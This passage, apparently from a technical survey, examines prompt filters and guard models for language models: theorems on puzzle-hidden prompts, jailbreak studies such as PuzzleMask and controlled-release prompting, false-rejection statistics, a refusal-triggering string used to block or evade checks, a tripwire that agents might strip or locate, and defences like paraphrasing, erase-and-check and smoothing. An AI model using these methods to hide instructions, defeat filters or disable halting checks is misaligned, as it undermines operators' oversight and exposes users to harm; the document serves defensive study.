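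Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, because their inputs and memory are limited. If an agent stops every program after 1,000 steps, a filter can determine what a program will do by running it for 1,000 steps in a sealed test environment. Amer and colleagues similarly note that there are finitely many texts within any fixed length limit, so a list of the forbidden ones would be an exact filter, although no single algorithm can produce the right list for every limit. They say Ball and colleagues showed that an efficient filter may not exist even where an exact one does.

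| What the filter has to decide | Can a program always decide it? | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text contain a listed control string? | Yes | One pass through the text |
| Does the attached code delete a file within 1,000 steps? | Yes | Up to 1,000 steps |
| Does the text hide a harmful prompt for *M*′? | Yes | About as much as *M*′ does |
| Does the attached code ever delete a file, with no limit on time or memory? | No | No amount is enough |

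For a deployed filter, the main obstacle is therefore usually the amount of computation required. Because the problem is undecidable in general, we still should not expect a method that works for every program and for text of every length.

Glukhov and colleagues also prove a result about outputs that does hold for texts of limited length. A user can ask the model to reply in a code that turns a forbidden text into one the filter permits, and then decode the reply. If the filter must block every text that some user could decode into a forbidden one, it has to block everything. But this includes some very odd codes, such as one that turns a recipe for explosives into "Good morning". To decode that reply, the user would need a codebook that already contains the recipe. Ordinary encryption needs only a short key, but its output looks random, so a filter could reject it unless the model also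 disguised it as prose. Glukhov and colleagues do not claim that the result extends to inputs.

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. NIST, the US standards agency where Vassilev works, presented the result in June 2026 as a reason to search continually for new attacks, update defences and prepare to recover from failures. That is good advice, but the proof does little to support it, because it shows only that a checker cannot prove certain true statements about how long a program must be to print a given forbidden prompt. A filter can block the prompt without proving any such statement. Vassilev also extends the claim to models with limited context windows, even though an exact filter for them exists in principle.

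### What this means for deployed models

Ball and colleagues prove that there is a model that defeats every sufficiently fast filter, but not that Claude, Gemini or any other particular model does. Quanta Magazine goes further than this proof in concluding that there always seems to be a way past whatever protections a company builds.

*M*′ has a built-in routine for recovering bits from wording and solving puzzles. Ball and colleagues admit that this behaviour is contrived. An ordinary model has no such routine, so an attacker would have to explain the decoding method in the prompt, where a filter might notice it. The danger is greater when an operator downloads a model from an untrusted source. Someone could have trained the model to respond to a hidden signal, and if it behaved normally on almost all other prompts, as *M*′ does, the operator's tests would probably not reveal this.

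Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses often become real ones. In 2016 a thief exploited a flaw that had seemed artificial to steal more than $60 million through programs on the Ethereum blockchain. This is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, though it doesn't show whether a particular model is vulnerable.

Two experiments looked for similar weaknesses in unmodified models. In Check Point Research's *PuzzleMask* (2026), four gatekeeper models let through every crafted prompt they received, apparently because finding the hidden instructions took more reasoning than a quick check allows. A stronger target model acted on those instructions in 17 of 18 trials. In *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025), Fairoze, Garg and colleagues got prohibited answers to all 12 test requests from three chat services and to 11 from a fourth. They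 attribute this to decoding work that a fast input filter lacks the resources to do.

Both results support the idea that an attacker can exploit a gap in computing power without changing the target. But Check Point's sample was small, and newer models have replaced most of those in the two studies. Neither attack used a true time-lock puzzle, and Fairoze and colleagues say that theirs has no formal connection to the theorem. A better filter might therefore recognise these particular disguises with little computation, which the theorem rules out for the prompts of *G*′.

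### What a defender can change

The most direct defence is to give the filter as much computing power as the target model. Fairoze and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, could recognise their attacks when used as a filter. It took about 3.5 seconds per prompt on average, compared with 52 milliseconds for the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard. Smaller increases in computing power helped less. Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, still missed the attacks when it reasoned before answering.

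Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, report that harmful outputs became less common as the filters' query limit rose, but never disappeared. They identified harm by looking for keywords, so this is weak evidence of how much harm remained.

Ball and colleagues object that a filter as capable as the model would itself have to be made safe, and an operator who had such a filter and could trust it could use it as the model. The objection is strong, but a filter needs no access to email or files and can return only a verdict, so its mistakes do less direct damage than an agent's. An attacker can still trick a language model into a wrong verdict, and no feasible amount of extra computing power helps the filter if the target model shares a key with the attacker.

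Another option is a monitor that reads the target model's activations. The theorem doesn't apply to such a monitor, because it assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals. The monitor can use what the model has already computed instead of repeating the work. But it has to run while the model is processing the prompt, so it can't stop the text from reaching the model.

An operator can also reduce the number of possible inputs. An eight-digit order number carries at most 27 bits, far too few for a puzzle. Glukhov and colleagues describe a stricter version in which users can send only prompts from a pre-approved list. If the list has 1,000 entries, each prompt carries about 10 bits, and the provider can test every entry in advance. But if the model remembers earlier messages, an attacker could spread a longer signal across hundreds of them, so the operator would also have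 to limit conversation length. Restricted grammars and paraphrasing apply the same idea to inputs that need more variety.

Finally, the operator can check the model's output. ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI resisted the attack by Fairoze and colleagues. These services often began a harmful answer and then removed it, which suggests that they were filtering outputs. Check Point's attack failed against Anthropic's Opus models, which had a classifier that ended the conversation when it detected the model working on a disguised prompt.

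Output filters also have limits. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a user can ask for harmless pieces of a malicious program in separate conversations and combine them afterwards. Ball and colleagues also prove that for some models and some definitions of harm, no efficient output filter works, even one that uses more computation than the model. They define harm through another hidden puzzle, so the proof is as contrived as *M*′. But they give a realistic example of harm that is hard to recognise, a complicated business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain kinds of client.

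An agent's actions are easier to check than its prose. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can be exact if someone has listed the harmful actions and the monitor can see and stop each action before it happens. For example, it could block every email to an address outside an approved list, however well the attacker hid the instruction to send one. But it could not detect a lie in an email to an approved address.

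## The cost of rejecting legitimate text

An operator who worries about missed attacks can make a filter stricter without using more computing power, but the filter will then block more harmless messages. Filters also misjudge some kinds of writing far more often than others, and an attacker can exploit a strict filter to block someone else's text.

### Moving one threshold

Suppose a filter gives higher scores to more suspicious texts and passes every text at or below a threshold. Ten harmless messages score 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8. Five attacks score 4, 6, 7, 9 and 9.

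| Threshold | Harmless messages rejected | Attacks passed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 5 |
| 5 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 5 |
| 3 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 5 |

A detection error trade-off curve plots the false rejection rate against the false acceptance rate for every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves the filter along this curve. Lowering both error rates at once requires a score that better separates legitimate text from attacks.

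In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured this trade-off for three detectors they had trained, using 872 harmless prompts from public collections, all on topics such as security or system prompts. They looked for a threshold that rejected at most 10 percent of these prompts and kept the F1 score on an ordinary test at 0.95 or higher. No threshold did both, and the best detector still rejected 22.6 percent on average.

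On a larger set that also included prompts the researchers had written themselves, one detector gave 32.1 percent of the harmless prompts a score of at least 0.9 out of 1. Many attacks had similar scores, so any threshold that let these prompts through would have let many attacks through too. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so everyday traffic should produce fewer errors.

### When attacks are rare

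Suppose a million texts reach a filter and 100 of them are attacks. The filter catches 95 percent of the attacks and rejects 0.1 percent of everything else. It therefore blocks 95 attacks and about 1,000 legitimate texts. The share of its rejections that are correct, called precision, is

95 / (95 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

Catching all 100 attacks would barely change the share of blocked texts that are attacks. Cutting the false rejection rate to 0.01 percent would raise that share to 49 percent, because the filter would then block only about 100 legitimate texts.

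Shire and Kim's most accurate detector shows the same effect. With nine harmless texts for every attack, 89.3 percent of its rejections would be correct, but this would fall to 7 percent with 999 harmless texts per attack.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUC of 0.879 that raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2 percent of the cases were attacks. AUC does not depend on how common attacks are, so a detector with a respectable AUC can still raise mostly false alerts when attacks are rare.

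The problem is worse for agents because they read many texts during one task, and a single false rejection can stop the task. If each text has a 1 percent chance of false rejection, independently of the others, a task with twenty texts has about an 18 percent chance of at least one false rejection.

### Which legitimate text gets rejected

A check for natural language penalises text that differs from the prose its scoring model expects:

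- Code and log files contain identifiers, times and error numbers that a model cannot predict.
- Formulas, tables and shopping lists lack the connecting words that make ordinary sentences predictable.
- Names are often rare, and a guest list may contain little else.
- A misspelling can split a familiar word into unusual tokens, and someone writing in a second language may combine words in unexpected ways.
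- A change of language in the middle of a sentence makes the next word improbable.

Jain and colleagues' figure of about one rejection in ten ordinary instructions is an average over five scoring models. With the windowed filter, the rate ranged from 2.5 to 16.2 percent, depending on which model supplied the probabilities. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), the guard model Llama Guard rejected only 1.4 percent of instructions from the same collection. Llama Guard checks for harmful content, so odd phrasing alone is less likely to trigger a rejection.

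Guard models have trouble with other formats, though. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen detectors on the text that tools return to agents. To get text that was certain to be harmless, Liu ran the correct tool calls for tasks in two benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without any attack. The table shows five of the detectors, and its last column gives the share of AgentDojo attacks each one caught when Liu set its threshold to reject 1 percent of harmless results.

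| Detector | Ordinary text rejected | AgentDojo results rejected | AgentDojo tasks blocked | τ-bench results rejected | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 2.1% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 69.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% |

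PIGuard gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a result that said only that a password had been updated. Errors like this probably help explain why Gemini completed about half as many tasks with PIGuard as without it in the tests by Nasr and colleagues.

The last two rows show that a detector can reject little legitimate text and still catch most attacks from a public benchmark. Horizon-Labs had trained on text in the formats that agents read. The benchmark's attacks were fixed, however, and Liu expects an attacker who knows the detector to get past it more often.

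Formatting causes many of the false rejections. Stripping the markup from software documentation cut PIGuard's rejections from 24.6 to 5.6 percent. But if a filter checks a stripped copy and passes on the original, an attacker could hide something in the markup.

Subject matter also affects how often filters reject legitimate text. The classifiers in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in one general test, but 26 percent in a much harder one. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection, which suggests that the smaller ones did not understand the questions well enough.

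### Writing about attacks

People who discuss prompt injection use the same words as people who attempt it. These words also appear in unrelated requests, such as when someone asks whether they can ignore a warning in their code. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test called NotInject from 339 harmless sentences that contain such words. They compared word frequencies in attacks and ordinary requests to find trigger words such as "ignore", had a language model write sentences with one, two or three of them, and checked the results by hand.

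| Guard | NotInject sentences passed | Other harmless text passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.7% | 95.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 90.8% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

Prompt Guard caught nearly every attack, but only because it rejected nearly all text, including the harmless sentences. Llama Guard 3 accepted almost all the harmless sentences but also let through most of the attacks.

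InjecGuard is Li and Liu's own model. They tested an early version on each token in its vocabulary separately and noted which ones it misclassified as attacks. They then generated 1,000 harmless sentences containing those tokens and retrained the model with them. The share of NotInject sentences it passed rose from 64.3 to 87.3 percent, and it caught slightly more attacks. Better training can therefore reduce both false alarms and missed attacks.

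The improvement did not extend to every kind of text. Liu found that InjecGuard and PIGuard gave the same score as each other on every input in the later study, so the model that did well on NotInject also rejected 29.5 percent of harmless tool results. Shire and Kim also found an uneven improvement when they added 419 harmless examples to a detector's training. The share of harmless prompts it rejected fell from 48.1 to 0.1 percent for prompts the researchers wrote for the test, but only from 31.4 to 31.0 percent for prompts from public collections.

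Newer guards do better on NotInject, although several still reject sentences more often when they contain more trigger words. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the guard Granite rejected 1.8 percent of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.6 percent of those with three. For Qwen3Guard, the rates were 0 and 3.5 percent.

### Requests in other languages

The bigram filter's frequent rejection of Finnish and Polish questions is an extreme case, but language can also change the verdicts of guard models.

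In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) used 1,220 recorded steps in which an agent was about to call a tool. They translated the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic and left everything else in English, including the action that the guard had to judge. They also made versions of the English requests with only the spacing changed, to measure how often a guard's verdict changed when the meaning had not.

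Among nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, translation into French changed 1.5 percentage points more verdicts than changes in spacing did, and translation into Amharic changed 4.4 points more. Some guards became stricter and others more lenient. When the request was in Amharic, Nemotron 3.5 (30 billion parameters) blocked 5.0 points more of the harmless steps, while Nemotron Nano (9 billion) caught 7.4 points fewer attacks. An Amharic speaker could therefore get more false rejections from one product and weaker protection from another.

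These averages can hide severe failures. Translating one instruction into Turkish made the guard TS-Guard block 92 percent of the steps for that task, up from 12 percent.

The largest models barely changed. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts in all five languages, but it also gave the same verdicts when it did not see the request. So its consistency may be weak evidence of how well it reads Amharic.

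Rewording the English requests had less effect than translating them, even when the rewording included typing errors. For every general-purpose guard, rewording changed the verdict at most 1.4 percentage points more often than changing only the spacing did. That is reassuring for people who misspell words, but these guards were judging an agent's actions. A fluency score depends directly on spelling, so it would probably change more.

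### Blocking other people's text on purpose

An attacker can also cause false rejections deliberately. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, found that adding about 30 characters to users' harmless requests could make Llama Guard 3 block more than 97 percent of them. The added text did not need to contain an obviously harmful request, so someone reading it might not realise its purpose.

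The study considered four kinds of attacker. The table shows the highest rates at which the models blocked or refused harmless requests.

| What the attacker can do | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|
| Add text to requests, with full access to the guard's parameters | Over 97% on Llama Guard 3 |
| Add text to requests, but see only the model's responses | 86.6% on Llama Guard 3, 15.5% on GPT-4o |
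| Put bad examples into the model's training data | 57.4% on GPT-3.5, 2.3% on GPT-4o |
| Put bad examples into the training data and a trigger phrase into requests | 77.8% on GPT-3.5, 12.5% on GPT-4o |

The first two attackers must change the template that a user's software adds to each request, for example by exploiting a security flaw or persuading the user to install a malicious template. Someone with that much access could often do more harm in other ways, although a series of refusals may attract less attention than a crash.

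The attack also worked less well when the added text landed at a random position or when the user's request was long. Text designed for Llama Guard 3 worked on GPT-4o only 0.7 percent of the time. Zhang, Xiong and Mao tried two existing defences, but both made the guard miss more than 70 percent of unsafe requests and wrongly reject more than 10 percent of safe ones.

A filter for natural language is easier to abuse in this way. If it rejects a whole document whenever one short window looks like gibberish, anyone who can edit the document can block it by typing random letters. They need neither access to the filter nor an optimisation program. The operator can limit the damage by removing only the passage that failed and telling the user that text is missing.

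Hostile text can also slow down guards that reason before answering. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that such text can trap them in very long checks, so these guards need a firm limit on computation.

### The string that stopped Claude

Anthropic's documentation once included a string that made Claude refuse to continue. Developers need to test how their software responds when a safety classifier stops Claude partway through an answer. The string let them do this without writing a dangerous request, as Frichette explains in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*.

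But an attacker could also put the string in a support ticket, a web page or a shared chat, and Claude would stop when it read the text. Many applications resend the whole conversation with each new message, so the string caused another refusal every time until someone removed it from the history or started a new conversation.

Frichette also describes using the string for evasion. If a company used Claude to check customers' activity for rule violations, a customer could stop the check by including the string. The application would be safe from this only if it treated a refusal as a reason to investigate.

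Some people used the string to keep Claude away from their work. The blogger Aphyr, who was trying to reduce spam written by language models, added it to every page of a blog. In Aphyr's tests, it worked only when formatted as computer code. One reader predicted that Anthropic would soon change the behaviour, and by May 2026 the string no longer had any effect.

A secret version could still serve as a tripwire. A company could train its model to stop whenever it reads a certain string, and put the string in files that no agent should open, such as those containing passwords. An agent that opened one would stop, and would stop again if restarted with the same history. This would take little effort, and false alarms would be rare as long as the string appeared nowhere else.

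The main weakness is that the string does not show who put it there. If the string leaked, malware authors could add it to their programs to stop a model from analysing them, and vandals could add it to public documents. An agent that suspected a tripwire could use another program to remove the string before reading a file. A group of agents could locate it by giving each member a different part of the file and seeing which members stopped.

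The company could replace a leaked string, but if the model learned the behaviour in training, the company would also have to retrain it. Ordinary code that searches the input and halts the model is easier to update, but an agent that can edit its own software could also disable it more easily. A secret tripwire might therefore help against a careless or unsuspecting agent inside one company. As a public signal for websites, it would be open to the same abuse as Anthropic's test string.

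### Choosing a response and a threshold

A filter does not have to discard every text that exceeds its threshold. The other options cost legitimate senders less, but leave different risks.

| Response | Effect on legitimate text | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reject it | The model never sees it | Attackers can block other people's documents |
| Quarantine it for review | It arrives late | Reviewers can fall behind or make mistakes |
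| Ask the sender to confirm or reword it | The sender has extra work | An attacker can confirm too, and a web page has no sender to ask |
| Pass it with fewer permissions | The model can read it but not take risky actions | The model can still give a misleading answer |

Quarantine takes a lot of reviewer time at scale. In the example with a million texts, a reviewer who spent two minutes on each of the 1,095 flagged texts would need about 36 hours. For an email assistant, it often makes more sense to reduce permissions, so that the assistant can summarise a suspicious message but needs the user's approval to send anything or open a file.

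The right threshold depends on how much harm an attack can do. Let *C* be the average cost of rejecting a legitimate text and *H* the average harm from an attack that passes. The filter in the example prevents 95 × *H* of harm and causes about 1,000 × *C*, so it is worth using if *H* is more than about 10.5 times *C*. For a single text with probability *p* of being an attack, rejection is worthwhile if

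*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If *H* is nine times *C*, the filter should reject texts that are more than 10 percent likely to be attacks, and if *H* is 999 times *C*, the threshold falls to 0.1 percent. A chatbot that only recommends recipes can therefore have a lenient filter, while an agent that can transfer money needs a strict one, at least before it makes a transfer. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) similarly suggests that more false alarms may be justified when checking a phone call that confirms a large transfer than when blocking routine calls. Checking only such high-value decisions can also raise precision, because attacks are likely to make up a larger share of them.

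In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, with a strict filter that passed flagged requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 rather than rejecting them. According to InternetUA's *Блокує безпечні промпти* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on reporting by TechCrunch, security researchers complained within a day that the filter flagged harmless work. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM said that even a request to read a blog post could trigger it. Matt Suiche, who works at the startup Tolmo, said that requests for secure code could too, but he thought it better to start strict and relax the rules later than to let dangerous requests through. These complaints don't show how often the filter was wrong.

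Anthropic also lets security professionals apply for fewer restrictions, according to cnBeta's *网络安全研究人员质疑Anthropic Fable安全护栏过于严格* (2026). This makes a strict default less harmful, because the people it would affect most can get an exemption. The exemption works for users with accounts, but not for people who write the web pages and emails that an agent reads.

These calculations assume the filter keeps catching the same share of attacks. If attackers adapt until the filter catches only 30 of the 100 in the example, it still rejects about 1,000 legitimate texts, and using it is justified only if *H* is more than 33 times *C*.

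## Rewriting or parsing the input instead of judging it

A filter that only judges text passes accepted text on unchanged, so an attacker who gets a text accepted controls every character the target model reads. A filter can instead convert the text before passing it on, for example by paraphrasing it, splitting the same characters into different tokens, or extracting a few values. The attacker then controls only what survives the conversion, which is most of the meaning for a paraphrase and almost nothing for an extracted order number.

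### Paraphrasing

In 2023, Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase prompts before passing them to three small open models. The attack was the same unreadable 20-token string they used in their perplexity tests, and it works only if the target model receives those exact tokens. ChatGPT's paraphrase usually omitted the string and reworded the request before it.

| Model | Attack, no defence | Attack, paraphrased | Harmful request without the string |
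|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed most of the adversarial string's effect but preserved the harmful request. This helped Vicuna, which refuses most such requests, but hardly helped Alpaca, which answers them even without the string.

Paraphrasing ordinary instructions lowered answer quality by about 10 percent on Vicuna and Alpaca and 15 percent on Guanaco. Part of the loss may have come from ChatGPT, which did the paraphrasing, occasionally answering an instruction instead of rewording it. Vicuna then received the answer as its prompt and thanked the user for the information.

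This mistake also points to a security problem, because the paraphraser is itself a language model and the attacker's text can steer it. Jain and colleagues, using full access to a different paraphraser, Llama 2, found an input that made it reproduce a ten-token attack string exactly. They expected this to be harder for an attacker without such access, but did not test it. Paraphrasing may scramble a message hidden in a text's choice of words, but Ball and colleagues' theorem on filters that edit prompts covers hidden signals that survive the edits.

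### Paraphrasing real documents

An injection written in ordinary prose doesn't depend on exact tokens. *PARSE* (Pai, 2026) tested such injections on 122 tasks with excerpts from company filings, US regulations, medical and scientific abstracts, and reports on software failures. A language model wrote the tasks and the injections, and the injections imitated each document's professional vocabulary.

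| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 91.8% |
| Plain paraphrase | 24.6% | 82.8% |
| Special markers around the document | 18.9% | 92.6% |
| Repeating the instruction after the document | 18.9% | 91.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 18.9% | 64.8% |
| PARSE | 15.6% | 86.9% |

Plain paraphrasing stopped one more attack than no defence, which is no evidence of a benefit (*p* = 0.500), though the test was too small to rule out a slight effect. In Pai's earlier tests on synthetic documents, paraphrasing had cut attack success by 55 to 84 percent, so results on synthetic documents may not predict results on real ones.

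The paraphrases also lost information. In one filing, a division's sales rose by $116.9 million to $380.1 million, but the paraphrase replaced these figures with "substantial revenue growth". An agent asked to calculate the growth rate could no longer do so.

PARSE, Pai's own system, tries to preserve such facts:

1. A language model identifies the document's field and scores how strongly the text directs the reader to do something. Documents that score below 0.5 get only a plain paraphrase.
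2. For the others, a model scores each sentence for signs of injection and lists the facts in the document.
3. A second model rewrites the suspicious sentences and has to keep every listed fact.
4. The first model checks that the facts are still there, and requests one more attempt if any are missing.

This takes three to five model calls and costs about one cent per document. An operator can do it when storing a document, so users don't have to wait.

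PARSE had the lowest attack success rate, but the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for the study's seven comparisons. It also sent 59 percent of the documents to the plain paraphrase, which had shown no benefit.

Pai did not test attackers who know how PARSE works, but describes two ways they might defeat it. They could word an injection mildly enough to get only the plain paraphrase. They could also present an instruction as a fact, and PARSE would then make sure it survived the rewriting. The second problem is hard to avoid, because a rewriter that must preserve facts has to identify them in text the attacker wrote.

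### Splitting the text into different tokens

Re-tokenizing changes the text less than rewriting it does. A defender can randomly skip some of the merges in byte-pair encoding, so that "studying" is split into "study" and "ing". This preserves every character, including the figures in a financial report, but may disrupt an attack string that depends on particular tokens.

When Jain and colleagues skipped 40 percent of the joins, the attack's success rate fell from 79 to 52 percent on Vicuna and from 95 to 52 percent on Guanaco, but rose from 70 to 78 percent on Falcon. Answer quality also suffered, with Vicuna's win rate in a comparison of answers falling from 54.4 to 47.6 percent.

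Unusual tokens can also weaken a model's own refusals. On Vicuna, plain harmful requests succeeded 6 percent of the time with normal tokens and 11 percent when 40 percent of the joins were skipped. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) looked for the cause in OLMo-2-7B, an open model, by training a small classifier to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts by the model's activations. The classifier recognised every harmful prompt with normal tokens, but only 60.3 percent when they split the prompts at random, and 31.7 percent when an attacker chose the splits. This defence also splits tokens at random, though a defender could split fewer than they did.

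Training can fix much of this. Wolf and colleagues trained the model to respond to re-tokenized prompts as it had responded to the normal versions. This cut the success rate of attacks that used chosen splits from 40 percent to about 2 percent, but somewhat reduced accuracy on other tests. Some versions of the training also made the model more vulnerable to added attack strings, which re-tokenizing is meant to stop.

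### Erasing tokens and checking what is left

None of these methods guarantees anything about an attack that nobody has tried. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a filter with a mathematical guarantee, called a certificate. The filter, erase-and-check, still judges the text, along with many shortened copies of it.

Suppose an attacker adds three meaningless tokens to the end of a harmful request, and an ordinary classifier then mistakes the request for a safe one. Erase-and-check works as follows:

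1. Give the whole prompt to the classifier.
2. Erase the last token and classify what is left.
3. Repeat until *d* tokens are gone, where *d* is a limit that the defender chose in advance.
4. Reject the prompt if the classifier flagged any version.

If *d* is at least three, one of the shortened copies is the original request without the attacker's tokens. The filter therefore rejects the prompt whenever the classifier recognises the original request. For a harmful request *R* and any addition *a* of at most *d* tokens,

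P(filter rejects *R* + *a*) ≥ P(classifier flags *R*)

The defender doesn't need to know what the attacker added. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible additions of exactly 20 tokens, but checking 20 shortened copies and the original covers them all.

Attackers can also put tokens elsewhere in the prompt, which forces the defender to erase more combinations. The table shows how many texts the defender must classify for a 20-token prompt, counting the whole prompt as one of them.

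| Where the attacker can add tokens | *d* = 3 | *d* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 4 | 7 |
| In one block anywhere | 58 | 106 |
| Anywhere, separately | 1,351 | 60,460 |

For the second row with *d* = 3, a program can erase one token in 20 ways, two neighbouring tokens in 19 ways and three in 18 ways. Counting the whole prompt as well gives 58. For the third row, the tokens don't have to be neighbours, so there are 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,350 ways to erase one, two or three of them.

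When Kumar and colleagues tested the third case, checking one short prompt with *d* = 6 took 28 seconds, even with a small, fast classifier. They also tested methods that erase only some of the combinations, which took a fraction of a second and caught most attacks but have no certificate.

The certificate is only as strong as the classifier. A classifier based on Llama 2 recognised 92 percent of 520 harmful requests with nothing added to them, so the certified detection rate was also 92 percent. A smaller classifier trained for the task recognised all 120 of its test requests, but these came from the same collection as its training examples, so it might well miss unfamiliar kinds of harmful request.

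More checks also create more chances of a false rejection. The trained classifier rarely caused them, probably because its training data included shortened copies of safe prompts. The filter built on it passed 98.3 percent of safe prompts when erasing blocks of up to 30 tokens, but the prompts in the study had at most 33 tokens. An email of 500 tokens has 9,810 blocks of up to 20 tokens to erase.

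Kumar and colleagues saw little reason for anyone to make a safe prompt look harmful, but someone could add one harmful sentence to a shared document to block it. The certificate would then help ensure that the document is rejected.

The certificate also doesn't apply if the attacker rewords the request or hides it in a story, because erasing tokens then doesn't leave a request that the classifier can recognize. Pratap and colleagues tested erase-and-check on their collection of fluent jailbreaks and found that erasing more tokens did not change the attacks' success rate.

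### Majority votes over altered copies

Randomised smoothing, originally a defence for image classifiers, adds random noise to several copies of an input and takes the majority verdict. *SmoothLLM* (2023) adapted the idea to prompts. It randomly changes some characters in each copy, has the target model answer every copy, and checks whether the attack worked in each case. It then returns an answer that matches the majority result. Changing 10 percent of the characters in an unreadable attack string could reduce its success rate to below 1 percent.

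If each of *N* altered copies independently defeats the attack with probability *α*, the chance that at least half of them do is

Σ C(*N*, *t*) *α*ᵗ (1 − *α*)ᴺ⁻ᵗ

where the sum runs over every *t* from *N*/2, rounded up, to *N*, and C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies. With five copies, the vote defeats the attack 94 percent of the time if *α* is 0.8, but only 32 percent of the time if *α* is 0.4. Voting therefore helps only if the noise usually breaks the attack. It also multiplies the cost, because the target model has to answer every copy.

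SmoothLLM's certificate assumed that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that this rarely holds. In one set of tests on Llama 2, the success rate after *k* changes followed

0.165 × e^(−0.1121*k*) + 0.0427

This gives about 10 percent after ten changes and never falls below 4 percent. They replaced the assumption with a weaker one, that the attack fails with at least a chosen probability after *k* changes. The weaker assumption is more realistic, but a defender has to estimate the probability from known attacks. The resulting certificate therefore gives little assurance against new kinds of attack, which a certificate is supposed to cover.

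Adding noise to the input can also make unsafe answers more likely. Pratap and colleagues found that changing characters made fluent jailbreaks more successful. In Wolf and colleagues' tests, eight random character changes raised the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests from 0 to 19.5 percent, with no attacker involved.

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces the noise with rewrites that preserve the meaning, such as paraphrases and summaries, but it has no certificate. Researchers are still developing certified versions, including *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026). *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) describes a trade-off in methods that show the classifier only a random part of each prompt. A smaller part is more likely to leave out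 the attacker's tokens but gives the classifier less to judge by.

### Extracting values

A filter can remove most of the attacker's choices by extracting a few values, such as a date or a web address, and discarding the rest of the text. *One Word Opens the Gate* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) tested this on typed decision models, which are small models that read a text and a question with fixed answers and return a probability for each answer. Some agents use them to decide whether to allow an action.

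The researchers generated descriptions of actions that an agent might propose, along with six security policies. One policy blocked any action that sends data outside the company. They tried two attacks on five models. In the first, the attacker adds a false note to a field, such as a claim that an outside address is an approved company server. In the second, the attacker uses a real value that looks permitted, such as an outside address that contains the company's own domain name. The table gives the range of average success rates across the models.

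| What makes the decision | False note | Misleading value |
|---|---|---|
| A model that reads the field as text | 20.1–66.2% | 16.7–66.7% |
| A model that reads only the parsed value | 0% | 20.3–50.0% |
| Ordinary code that reads the parsed value | 0% | 0% |

Parsing stopped the first attack completely because the note is not part of the address. The misleading address got through parsing because it is valid, and the models still judged it partly by its appearance. Code that checked whether the address ended with the company's domain made the right decision in every case, regardless of what else the address contained.

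Separating the fields without parsing them was much less reliable. It stopped attacks written elsewhere in the description, but when the attacker wrote in the fields themselves, the success rate reached 100 percent on at least one policy for four of the models, and 55.7 percent for the fifth.

Azizi and colleagues conclude that if a program can parse the input well enough to protect the model, it can also make the decision without the model. Their conclusion is convincing for rules about addresses, file paths or recorded approvals. But their test favoured code, because they generated each description from the same attributes that the policies used. Their three collections of real messages had no fields to parse and no rule to apply. A program can extract the sender and date of a complaint, for example, but a person or a model still has to read the complaint to decide whether it is justified.

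### A grammar for calendar requests

The strictest filter accepts only sentences that its designer has planned for, as language-theoretic security recommends. Suppose an assistant manages a company's meeting rooms and takes requests from strangers. Its designer could permit only these sentences:

```
request  = book | move | cancel
book     = "Book " length " minutes with employee " staff " on " date " at " time "."
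move     = "Move meeting " number " to " date " at " time "."
cancel   = "Cancel meeting " number "."
length   = "30" | "60"
staff    = one of 200 staff numbers
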